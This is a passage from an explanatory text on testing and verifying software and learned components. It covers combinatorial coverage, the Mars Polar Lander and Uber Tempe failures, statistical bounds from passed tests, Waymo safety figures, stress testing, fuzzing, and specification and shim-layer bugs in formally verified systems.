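| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| TCAS module | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

No failure needed more than six conditions. Of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a service unavailable, none needed more than three. Testing all pairs would have missed between 3 and 47 per cent of the failures in the table. The 47 per cent comes from TCAS, where researchers planted the faults, according to NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

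If every fault in a program needs at most *t* conditions to trigger it, testing all *t*-way combinations finds every fault. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", while acknowledging that they cannot guarantee to find every defect. The mathematics is sound, but there are several reasons to doubt that every fault in a new system needs so few conditions.

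The studies could count only failures that somebody had already found, and faults that depend on many factors are harder to find. Suppose a program has 100 faults that each occur only when two factors have particular values, and 100 that each require eight, and every factor has four equally likely values. In 1,000 random uses, people would encounter virtually all of the two-factor faults but only one or two of the eight-factor ones. About 98 per cent of the faults in the bug reports would then be two-factor faults, although these make up only half of the faults in the program.

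NIST cites several studies that avoid this bias, in which tests of all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found. But exhaustive testing is possible only for systems with few combinations, so these studies provide less evidence about large ones.

In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the medical device failures needed at most two conditions. These devices were already in use, so one might have expected testing and use to have removed the simple faults first. But in the network security products, only 17 per cent of failures had a single condition. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and the complicated failures may be over-represented among the other 233. For the browser and server, the researchers counted conservatively because reports were unclear, so some of the high numbers may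 be too high.

Another difficulty is that the researchers counted conditions after the failure, when they knew which ones mattered. A tester has to list the factors and their values in advance, as a specialist points out in *Conversations*, a Dr. Dobb's Journal interview about combinatorial testing. Kuhn (2012) gives the example of a failure that occurred when an altitude setting was 0 metres and the flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. A tester who chose flow rates of 3, 5 and 10 litres per minute could cover every pair of listed values and never trigger the failure.

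The structure of ordinary code helps explain why failures usually depend on so few variables. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 conditions from `if` and `while` statements in aircraft software. Of these, 74 per cent depended on one variable and 99 per cent on at most four. Failures generally involved more variables than single statements did, perhaps because statements can be nested.

### When a component is learned

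Even the first layer of the robot's neural network can combine all 4,096 pixels in a single sum, rather than choosing between a few branches based on a few variables. A fault may therefore depend on thousands of pixels together, so the table of past failures provides little evidence about neural networks.

Pixels are also poor factors for a covering array. If each pixel is either dark or light, 16 images of 4,096 pixels can cover all four combinations of values for every pair of pixels. The first image is entirely dark, which covers the dark-dark combination. Each pixel is light in exactly eight of the other 15 images, and no two pixels have the same set of eight. This is possible because there are 6,435 ways to choose eight images from 15. Any two pixels are both light in at least one image because 8 + 8 is more than 15, and each is light in some image where the other is dark because their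 sets differ. The 2-way coverage is 100 per cent, but if the sets are chosen at random, the images are visual noise and none shows a person.

Engineers can instead use factors that describe the scene, such as lighting, distance and clothing. In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman describe how to measure how well training and test data cover combinations of such factors, using information recorded about each image. Their example describes four animals by whether they have hair, whether they bear live young and whether they live in the ocean or in woods. The orca, wolf, otter and owl cover ten of the 12 possible pairs of values. The set lacks an animal that has hair but doesn't bear live young, which a platypus would supply, and one that lives in the ocean but doesn't bear live young, which a penguin would supply.

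Testers can use the same idea to compare two data sets. The share of value combinations in the network's intended setting that are missing from its training data indicates how much of that setting is unfamiliar. Lanus and Freeman report an experiment in which a network that learned to classify images of aircraft in Southern California did worse in Northern California, while a network trained in the north did as well in the south. The northern images covered 10 per cent more of the southern value pairs than the southern images covered of the northern ones. This fits the theory, but the experiment covered only one pair of regions, which may differ in other ways.

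Other experiments changed the data deliberately. Adding a few images that supplied missing combinations improved accuracy in the new setting more than adding the same number of random images. Networks tested on a modified set of handwritten digits did better on images whose combinations all appeared in the training data than on images with combinations missing from it. To find out which factors matter, researchers can remove one combination from the training data, retrain the network and test it on images with and without that combination. For satellite images of aircraft, image resolution and time of day affected both the share of reported aircraft that were real and the share of real aircraft that were reported, but the camera's maximum tilt affected neither.

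These results suggest that gaps in coverage are a useful warning sign. Full coverage is much weaker evidence that a network is reliable, because it shows only that each combination is present. One photograph of a person in dark clothing and dim light covers that pair, but a network may recognise this person and miss another in the same conditions, so each combination needs many photographs. The list of factors may also omit something that matters, such as a reflective floor.

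Other measures are based on activity inside the network. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that at least one test activates. It resembles the share of a program's lines that tests run, but it can be complete even when the tests are poor. For example, the network described earlier computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂) − ReLU(−*x*₂). If training had produced ReLU(3 − *x*₂) as the first term instead, the network would ignore *x*₁. The inputs (3, 2) and (3, −2) would together activate all three units, and the output would correctly be 3 both times, but the output for (9, 2) would also be 3 instead of 9.

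Evidence from trained networks also counts against neuron coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test images that raised neuron coverage, but the higher coverage went with fewer detected defects and less natural images. A high coverage score is therefore not a good reason to believe that tests would have found a network's faults.

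When a programmer changes one function, engineers can often work out which tests the change affects. But retraining a network can change every weight, so a combination that worked before may now fail, and engineers have to repeat the whole test set. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a guide for military testers, warns more generally that testers who cannot explain a system's decisions cannot draw conclusions about how it will behave in untested situations. It also recommends testing autonomous systems together with the people and machines they will meet, because new behaviour can arise when they interact.

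### Mars Polar Lander

NASA expected a short break in contact with its Mars Polar Lander during the landing on 3 December 1999, but never heard from it again. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from JPL, which managed the mission, gives the probable cause as a software fault that shut down the descent engines too early. The lander sent no data during the descent, so the review board could not rule out other causes, but it had little doubt about this one.

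Sensors in the lander's legs were supposed to detect contact with the ground so that the software could switch off the engines. The legs unfolded high above the surface, and the jolt could make a sensor report contact for a moment. The software should have disregarded such early signals, but it stored them. In simplified form, it worked like this:

```
repeat during descent:
    if a leg sensor reports contact:
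        touchdown := true
    if altitude < 40 metres and touchdown:
        shut down engines
```

A false signal at leg deployment sets *touchdown* to true, and nothing resets it. The engines keep running until the lander falls below 40 metres, when the software reads the stored value and shuts them down. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reports that the lander would have hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour. Setting *touchdown* to false at 40 metres would remove the fault.

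A test of the legs alone would pass, because a brief signal does no harm by itself. A test of the landing software alone would also pass if it began at 40 metres with *touchdown* set to false. To expose the fault, engineers would have to run the software continuously from before the legs unfold until the lander is below 40 metres, simulate a false touchdown signal as the legs unfold, and check that the engines stay on.

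The order of events matters here, and an ordinary covering array does not vary it. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues warned that their approach might work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. The 2010 guide describes sequence covering arrays, which contain every order of any *t* events. Two tests cover both orders of any two events if the second test reverses the order of the first. If the events had included a false contact signal and the descent below 40 metres, one of the two tests would have put them in the dangerous order. Ten events have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but 14 tests cover every order of any three of them.

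Before the landing, a JPL team of more than 50 experts listed a premature touchdown signal among the possible causes of failure. The contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied them, but the software did not behave as intended. The project was short of money and used cheaper analysis and modelling in place of some system tests. After the loss, repeated ground tests supported the premature signal as the explanation, SpaceRef reports.

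### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

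Uber's software classified each object it detected and predicted the object's path from its class and previous positions. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its previous positions. It treated objects in the class "other" as stationary.

The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. The table shows the main steps.

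| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
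| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane | Withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The delay at 1.2 seconds was also part of the design. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt increase in braking, the software withheld braking for one second. Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and it relied on the operator to intervene. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision after that second, the software only slowed the vehicle gradually. The vehicle was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before the impact.

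The software detected the pedestrian early enough for the vehicle to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the vehicle was about 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. Within Uber's own braking limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). The revised software keeps an object's previous positions when it reclassifies the object.

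The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The collision therefore required several conditions at once: an object that was hard to classify, a path across the traffic lanes, an inattentive operator and no independent emergency brake.

Engineers could have exposed the lost history without a road test or a camera. They could have given the path-prediction software a series of positions moving steadily across the lanes, changed the object's class from "vehicle" to "bicycle" halfway through, and checked that the predicted path still crossed the road. The expected result is easy to state because a new label does not change how an object moves.

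A test of the whole combination would have needed a dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed track, away from a crosswalk, with the vehicle moving at the speed it drove in Tempe and the operator not reacting. A covering array would include this test only if somebody had listed each of those values. According to the NTSB, the design did not allow for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, so a list of test conditions based on that design could easily have omitted them too.

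## How much confidence passed tests give

Even if the warehouse robot passes every test its engineers devise, they still need to know how often it might fail at work. Dijkstra's remark implies that passed tests can't show it will never fail, but they can support an upper limit on the probability of failure.

### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the probability that the robot breaks its speed rule in an encounter with a person. If *N* test encounters are independent, it passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The engineers look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

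(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit is therefore about 0.3 per cent.

The 95 per cent describes the test method. A robot whose true failure probability is above 3/*N* has at least a 95 per cent chance of failing one or more of *N* tests. The figure is not the probability that this particular robot is below the limit, which would also depend on what the engineers knew beforehand.

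The medical research note *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a more general formula that allows other confidence levels. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95 per cent, the 3 rises to 4.7 if the robot fails one test and 6.3 if it fails two.

Even with a failure rate below 0.3 per cent, a robot that meets 200 people a day could break the rule every other day. To support a claim of at most one failure in ten years, or 730,000 encounters, the robot would have to pass about 2.2 million tests.

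### What the bound assumes

The limit holds only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use. A covering array is not a random sample, because it includes rare combinations about as often as common ones. Passing all 151 tests of an array for triples therefore does not justify a limit of 3/151. Leaving out a condition is worse. Suppose 2 per cent of encounters happen in dim light, but all 3,000 tests took place in bright light. The limit of 0.1 per cent then applies only to bright light. If the robot fails to detect anyone in dim light, its overall failure rate is at least 2 per cent.

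Engineers cannot easily fill such gaps by reasoning about a learned component. According to the National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023), engineers cannot reliably predict from existing theory how well a learned model will perform in new environments, and tests in controlled settings give overly optimistic results.

The tests must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 10,000 frames in less than six minutes, but most of them are nearly identical. If the frames show only 100 different people, it is safer to count them as 100 tests, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.03 to 3 per cent. The same problem arises when a team tests a language model on thousands of rewordings of a few dozen questions.

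The limit of 3/*N* assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*N*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises that when researchers claim a drug had no serious adverse effects, readers should ask how thoroughly they looked for them. Breaches of the robot's speed rule are easy to measure, but a person or another model may have to judge an agent's written answers, and either can overlook an error.

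Finally, the system must stay the same. Retraining produces a different network, so the count of passed tests starts again at zero. An engineer could argue that some of the old evidence still applies, but would need a reason to think the new version fails no more often than the old one. The surroundings can change too, for instance if the warehouse staff get new uniforms.

### Failure rates too low to test

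For a system that runs continuously, the same calculation uses hours instead of tests. After *T* hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/*T* per hour. Supporting a claim of at most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour therefore requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years.

Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993, while working at NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They report that engineers of life-critical systems had traditionally required failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. In their main example, a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

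They also examined two ways of reaching such numbers with less testing. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and extrapolate from that trend. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. The fitted curve predicted that the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug is harder to find than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

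The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, a system that executes once a second has a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the probability could be as high as 10⁻². In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Even an experiment that found no joint failures would not establish independence, because joint failures that occur once in 10 million hours would probably not appear in a 100-year test.

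Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either weaken the requirements or give up on confirming by experiment that software meets them. Littlewood similarly finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that one can scientifically justify claiming only relatively modest levels of reliability. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but acknowledges, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

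### Miles of driving

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied the bound to self-driving cars. Crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

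This distance is a minimum, because human drivers would cause about three deaths over it, and a fleet that was twice as safe would still have only a 22 per cent chance of causing none. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths, to estimate the fatality rate to within 20 per cent. Testing for less serious outcomes takes much less driving because they are more common. A few million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human injury rate.

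*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes several estimates that billions of miles are needed because they use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a different method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism does not affect the figure of 275 million miles in *Driving to Safety*, because that figure comes from the exact probability of seeing no deaths.

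Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has driven nearly that far. Its reported mileage for five areas adds up to 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. But the record includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a 2026 news article, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was struck by another car. Waymo may well have been blameless, but the death still counts here because the human fatality rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the distance required rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

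The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55. That implies about three crashes instead of 58. If Waymo's estimate for human drivers is right, we can be 95 per cent confident that the reduction is at least about 87 per cent. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered 50 million earlier miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

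These figures also illustrate the assumptions behind the bound. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison excludes motorways and covers areas where it hardly ever snows, and that Waymo could not adjust for the time of day. The miles go back to 2019, so they cover many versions of the software. Waymo added 50 million miles in the three months to June 2026. At that rate, it would have to run a single version unchanged for more than 16 months to cover 275 million miles.

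### Ways to need fewer tests

Running many units in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the total amount of testing. With 10,000 robots, the 342,000 years become 34. Waymo's fleet of more than 4,000 cars would need about 86 years of continuous driving to accumulate 3 billion hours. The method assumes that all units run the same software and that together they encounter the conditions of wider use. Tests on public roads also expose other people to the risk before anyone has shown that it is small.

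Bayesian statistics can also count evidence from before the tests. An engineer assigns probabilities to the possible values of *p* and updates them after each test. If every value of *p* is equally likely at the start, *N* passed tests give a limit of about 3/(*N* + 1), almost the same as before. If the earlier evidence is worth *M* passed tests, the limit becomes about 3/(*M* + *N*). So an engineer who claims a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour after 10,000 hours of testing needs earlier evidence worth nearly 3 billion hours, and the tests add almost nothing to it.

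A different Bayesian argument starts from the possibility that a program has no faults at all. Let θ be the probability of this before testing, and suppose that a faulty version would fail each test with probability *p*. After *N* passed tests, the probability that the program is free of faults is

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ᴺ).

If θ is 0.9 and *p* is 1 in 1,000, 3,000 passed tests raise the probability from 90 to 99.5 per cent. If *p* is 1 in a million, the same tests raise it only to 90.03 per cent. The argument suits a small program with a machine-checked proof, for which 90 per cent may be a reasonable starting point. It helps little with the robot's perception network, because nobody expects a network to recognise every person in every image.

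Simulation can provide the number of hours needed. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 computers completes 3 billion simulated hours in 300 real hours. Testing can also save time when a system seldom receives an input. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test, a system with one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach their target. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing saves time only if the tests run faster than the real system. Someone also has to check each answer, which may take longer than producing it, and the simulated situations must occur and turn out as they would in reality.

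### Interpolating between tests

Engineers who test physical machines seldom need millions of tests, because they can infer what happens between the points they tried. Suppose the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It stops within 0.25 metres from a speed of 1 metre per second, within 1 metre from 2 metres per second, and within 2.25 metres from 3 metres per second. For an untested speed of 2.5 metres per second, a straight line between the last two results predicts 1.625 metres. The true distance is 1.5625 metres, about 6 centimetres less.

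For a smooth curve, the error of such a prediction is at most *h*²/8 times the largest second derivative, where *h* is the gap between test points. The second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends, is 0.5 here, and *h* is 1, so the error is at most 0.0625 metres. Three tests therefore cover every speed from 1 to 3 metres per second. The limit on how sharply the curve can bend comes from the physics of braking, and the tests alone could not have established it.

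Ordinary software can also change its behaviour abruptly. The faulty buffer program works with one message in the buffer and fails once there are two. But a programmer can often see in the code where behaviour changes. If a line tests whether a grey level is above 127, the tester can try 127 and 128. A trained network also changes its answer at certain boundaries, but no line of code shows where they are.

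The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that comprehensive testing of a system with a large state space is feasible only if testers can describe its range of performance well enough to interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them. Machine learning lacks an underlying theory that would make this possible, and small changes in input often cause chaotic changes in output.

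The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook likewise concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include unpredictable outputs, opaque models, the large number of parameters and the complicated way outputs depend on the training data. Developers also tend to change these systems quickly. As a result, testers and decision makers have trouble generalising from particular tests. The guidebook treats AI that programmers write by hand, such as expert systems, as ordinary software for testing purposes. It recommends involving testers early in development and using formal methods to complement physical tests, while the office's statement calls for testing to continue after a system enters service.

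Networks do have a limit on how fast their outputs can change, but it is often too loose to help. If each of ten layers can at most triple the difference between two inputs, the whole network can multiply that difference by up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. If a test image then scores 1 higher for "person" than for "no person", this limit guarantees the same answer only for inputs within about 0.00002 of that image. Verifiers compute tighter limits, and a proof of local robustness in effect guarantees interpolation around one image, but the guarantee does not reach as far as the next test photograph.

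### Searching for rare failures

When failures are rare, most random tests cover situations the system handles well. Engineers can instead test situations where they expect failures to be more likely. Whether they can still calculate a failure rate depends on how they chose the tests.

#### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, engineers make dangerous conditions more common in a simulation, then correct the estimated failure rate to account for the change. Suppose the robot fails only when its load is heavy, the light is dim and a person is walking quickly towards it. If each condition independently holds in 1 per cent of encounters, and the robot fails half the time when all three hold, the true probability of failure per encounter is 0.01³ × 0.5, or 1 in 2 million.

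The engineers run 10,000 simulated encounters in which each condition holds half the time. All three hold in about 1,250 runs, and the robot fails in about 625 of those. The combination occurs once in a million encounters in reality but once in eight in the simulation, so each simulated failure counts as 8 millionths of a failure. The estimate is 625 × 0.000008 / 10,000, or 1 in 2 million, with a standard error of about 4 per cent. Ordinary random simulation would need about 1.3 billion runs to be equally precise.

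Importance sampling therefore gives a failure rate, provided the engineers know how common each condition is in reality. The estimate can still be badly wrong without any sign of trouble. Suppose the robot also fails when a person wears a reflective vest, and the engineers made vests much rarer in the simulation than they are in the warehouse. Most sets of 10,000 runs might then contain no such failure, and the estimate would look precise but be too low.

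#### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to look for failures in the system being tested. The program controls the surroundings in a simulator, for example by moving a pedestrian or adding errors to a sensor. It receives a reward when the system fails and a larger one if the events leading to the failure are likely. Over many runs, it learns which disturbances to try.

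Suppose sensor errors follow a normal distribution. One failure requires a single error of four standard deviations, and another requires four successive errors of 1.5 standard deviations. Relative to a run without errors, their likelihoods are e⁻⁸ and e⁻⁴·⁵. The second failure is about 33 times as likely as the first, so the search favours it, although a tester might have thought first of one large error.

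Agogino's *AI Verification Tools* recommends NASA's AdaStress testing tool for systems that are too complex to verify formally and have too many possible inputs for random testing. AdaStress needs no access to a system's inner workings, so it can test large neural networks. Agogino reports that it can find previously unknown failure conditions with few samples, but gives no figures for comparing it with random testing.

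The method finds failures and estimates how likely each one is, but it does not give an overall failure rate, because other sequences of events may also lead to failure. A search that finds no failures does not justify the 3/*N* limit either, because the program chose its tests based on earlier results, so they are neither independent nor typical of use.

#### Fuzzing

Fuzzing runs a program on many random or randomly altered inputs and checks for crashes or wrong results. Donaldson describes a fuzzer called CLsmith that found more than 50 bugs in compilers for OpenCL, a language for programming graphics processors. Most of the bugs were in commercial products.

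Crashes are easy to recognise, but testers need some way to tell when a result is wrong. Donaldson's next tool, GraphicsFuzz, tested compilers for programs that draw images. The languages used for these programs leave the precision of calculations open, so no single image is correct. The tool therefore altered each program in ways that should not affect the picture, such as adding code that never runs, and compared the images from the original and altered versions. A large difference revealed a bug. The tool found bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver that the team tried. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs.

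Testers can use the same idea on the robot's network without defining what a person looks like. If the network reports a person in a frame, it should normally also report one in the frame's mirror image. A disagreement reveals an error, but agreement does not rule one out, because the network may miss the person in both images.

Fuzzing only reveals failures. Donaldson points out that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on how reliable the program already is, including how much it has been fuzzed before, as on how good the fuzzer is. If a fuzzer finds fifty bugs in one compiler and five in another, the first does not necessarily fail ten times as often in use, because most users may never write a program that triggers any of them.

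### What a simulator leaves out

Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing normally depend on a simulator, as does fuzzing when the target is a robot. None of these methods can find a failure whose cause is missing from the simulator. For example, if the simulator does not model reflections on a wet floor, the robot will never mistake a reflection for an empty aisle in simulation, however many tests are run.

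Conditions that a simulator omits can add more to the failure probability than all the conditions it includes. Suppose importance sampling correctly gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per encounter for the simulated conditions, but the simulator omits wet, reflective floors. If such floors occur in one encounter in 100,000 and the robot fails in a tenth of those encounters, they add 10⁻⁶ to the failure probability. The true probability is then about 1,000 times the estimate.

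Simulators can also produce failures that could not happen in reality, for example because a simulated person moves impossibly fast. Engineers can check whether a suspicious failure is real by replaying the run on a test track, but this does not reveal failures that the simulator never produced.

Testers can check the simulator by rerunning randomly chosen real encounters in it and comparing the outcomes. If the simulated and real outcomes agree in all of 1,000 encounters, the zero-failure bound limits the disagreement rate to 0.3 per cent. That limit is 3 million times the 10⁻⁹ failure probability that the simulation was supposed to establish.

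## Checking what a finished proof leaves out

Like a simulation, a proof cannot reveal failures whose causes it leaves out. A proof can be logically correct even if its specification permits a dangerous failure or its assumptions do not hold in the warehouse. An engineer who hears that a system is "formally verified" therefore has to find out exactly what the proof covers.

### Five questions about a verified system

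Five questions, asked in this order, bring out most of what such a claim leaves open:

1. Which property does the proof establish?
2. Does it apply to a design, source code, a compiled program or a trained network?
3. What does it assume about the environment?
4. Which tools checked it?
5. Does the running version match the verified one?

Suppose the warehouse robot's manufacturer claims to have formally verified its speed limit. Buyers will probably take this to mean that the robot never exceeds walking speed, 1.4 metres per second, when a person is less than two metres away.

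The theorem is that motor control never requests more than 1.4 metres per second while the latest report places a person within 5.8 metres. This is weaker than a guarantee about actual speed and distance, because the robot is still moving faster than 1.4 metres per second while it brakes, and the report may be wrong.

The engineers proved the theorem for a model of motor control, and a programmer then wrote the code by hand. The proof does not rule out a mistake in that step, such as reading a speed in kilometres per hour as metres per second. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes such faults in programs based on Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data identical on several servers. Raft has a formal specification, but the programs also depend on assumptions that programmers made when turning it into code. Antithesis sells testing tools, so it has an interest in pointing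 this out.

To derive the property buyers care about from the theorem, the engineers relied on the earlier calculation of the 5.8 metres and assumed that the network reports everyone within that distance. The calculation depends on the robot's braking, its delay and people's walking speed. The engineers can measure the braking and the delay on a test track, but nobody has proved the assumption about the network.

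The tools include the model checker and, for the finished program, the compiler and processor. If the engineers had worked in a proof assistant, they could have used it to list the axioms the theorem depends on. In the vancomycin example, the list would include the network verifier's result, which Rocq accepted without proof.

An engineer can check whether the robot is running the software the manufacturer verified by comparing the two versions' cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. The comparison should include settings. For example, if a technician changes the walking speed in a settings file from 1.4 to 2, the robot may drive too fast even though the program's code is unchanged.

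### Specifications that allow the wrong program

A programmer might specify a sorting function by requiring that no element of the output is larger than the next one. This program satisfies the specification:

```
sort(list):
    return []
```

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. An empty list has no elements in the wrong order, so a verifier will correctly report that the program meets its specification. Requiring every output element to come from the input does not help, because an empty list meets that condition too. Requiring every input element to appear in the output rules out this program, but still allows one that drops duplicates and turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification is right only if it also requires each value to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input.

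A June 2026 presentation by Lean's developers describes how an AI system converted zlib, a C library for compressing data, to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. The theorem covers every input that fits within the decompressor's size limit, but it is easy to overinterpret. It does not require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so a compressor that changed nothing could satisfy a theorem of the same form. It also does not imply that other programs can read the file. The converted library passed zlib's test suite, which is separate evidence that it works.

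Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found two specification errors in systems with machine-checked proofs. One was in IronFleet, which makes several servers behave like one. If a client receives no reply, it resends its request, and the servers should carry that request out only once. IronFleet did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the intended property differently, and they added a comment to the code to clarify this.

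The other error was in a small photo-sharing program that came with Chapar, a verified data store. The program was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo. It tested whether the post was there, then mistakenly tested the post again instead of the photo, so the second test could never fail.

Engineers can look for such gaps by breaking a program on purpose and checking whether it still passes verification. For example, they could replace the sorting function's code with `return []`, or delete the line that slows the robot down. Fonseca and colleagues automated this for IronFleet with a tool that disables random pieces of code. Depending on the function, the tool took an average of between 18 and 8,015 attempts to disable the protection against repeated requests in a way that still passed verification.

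### Where bugs survived in verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months examining IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, which implements Raft. They read the code, tested the systems with simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not rule out carrying out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
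| Code connecting the verified program to its surroundings | 11 | Verdi could lose data if a server crashed at the wrong moment |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The connecting code, which the study calls the shim layer, handles the network, the disk and the operating system. Verdi's shim layer regularly saved a snapshot of the server's data, but it discarded the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash between the two steps destroyed the data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate of an old update could then overwrite a newer one.

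One crash occurred in code generated from a verified program. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server built the list of missing entries with a function that called itself once per entry, and that second server ran out of stack memory. The function computed the right list, but the proof did not cover how much memory it needed.

The build tool's bug was worse in one respect, because it could make any program look verified. The tool read Dafny's summary, which reported no errors, and stopped before the message that the prover had failed. IronFleet's download included a prover that could not start, so even a program with a false assertion passed.

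The absence of protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes is good evidence that the proofs worked. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bugs from a year of reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger, have more features and have many more users. Three research prototypes are also a small sample. But there is a clear reason to expect the difference, because a fault in verified code survives only if a second fault in the specification or a tool hides it, while a single mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a bug.

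The bugs were in a small part of everything the proofs relied on, typically a few hundred lines, so testers can focus on that part. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

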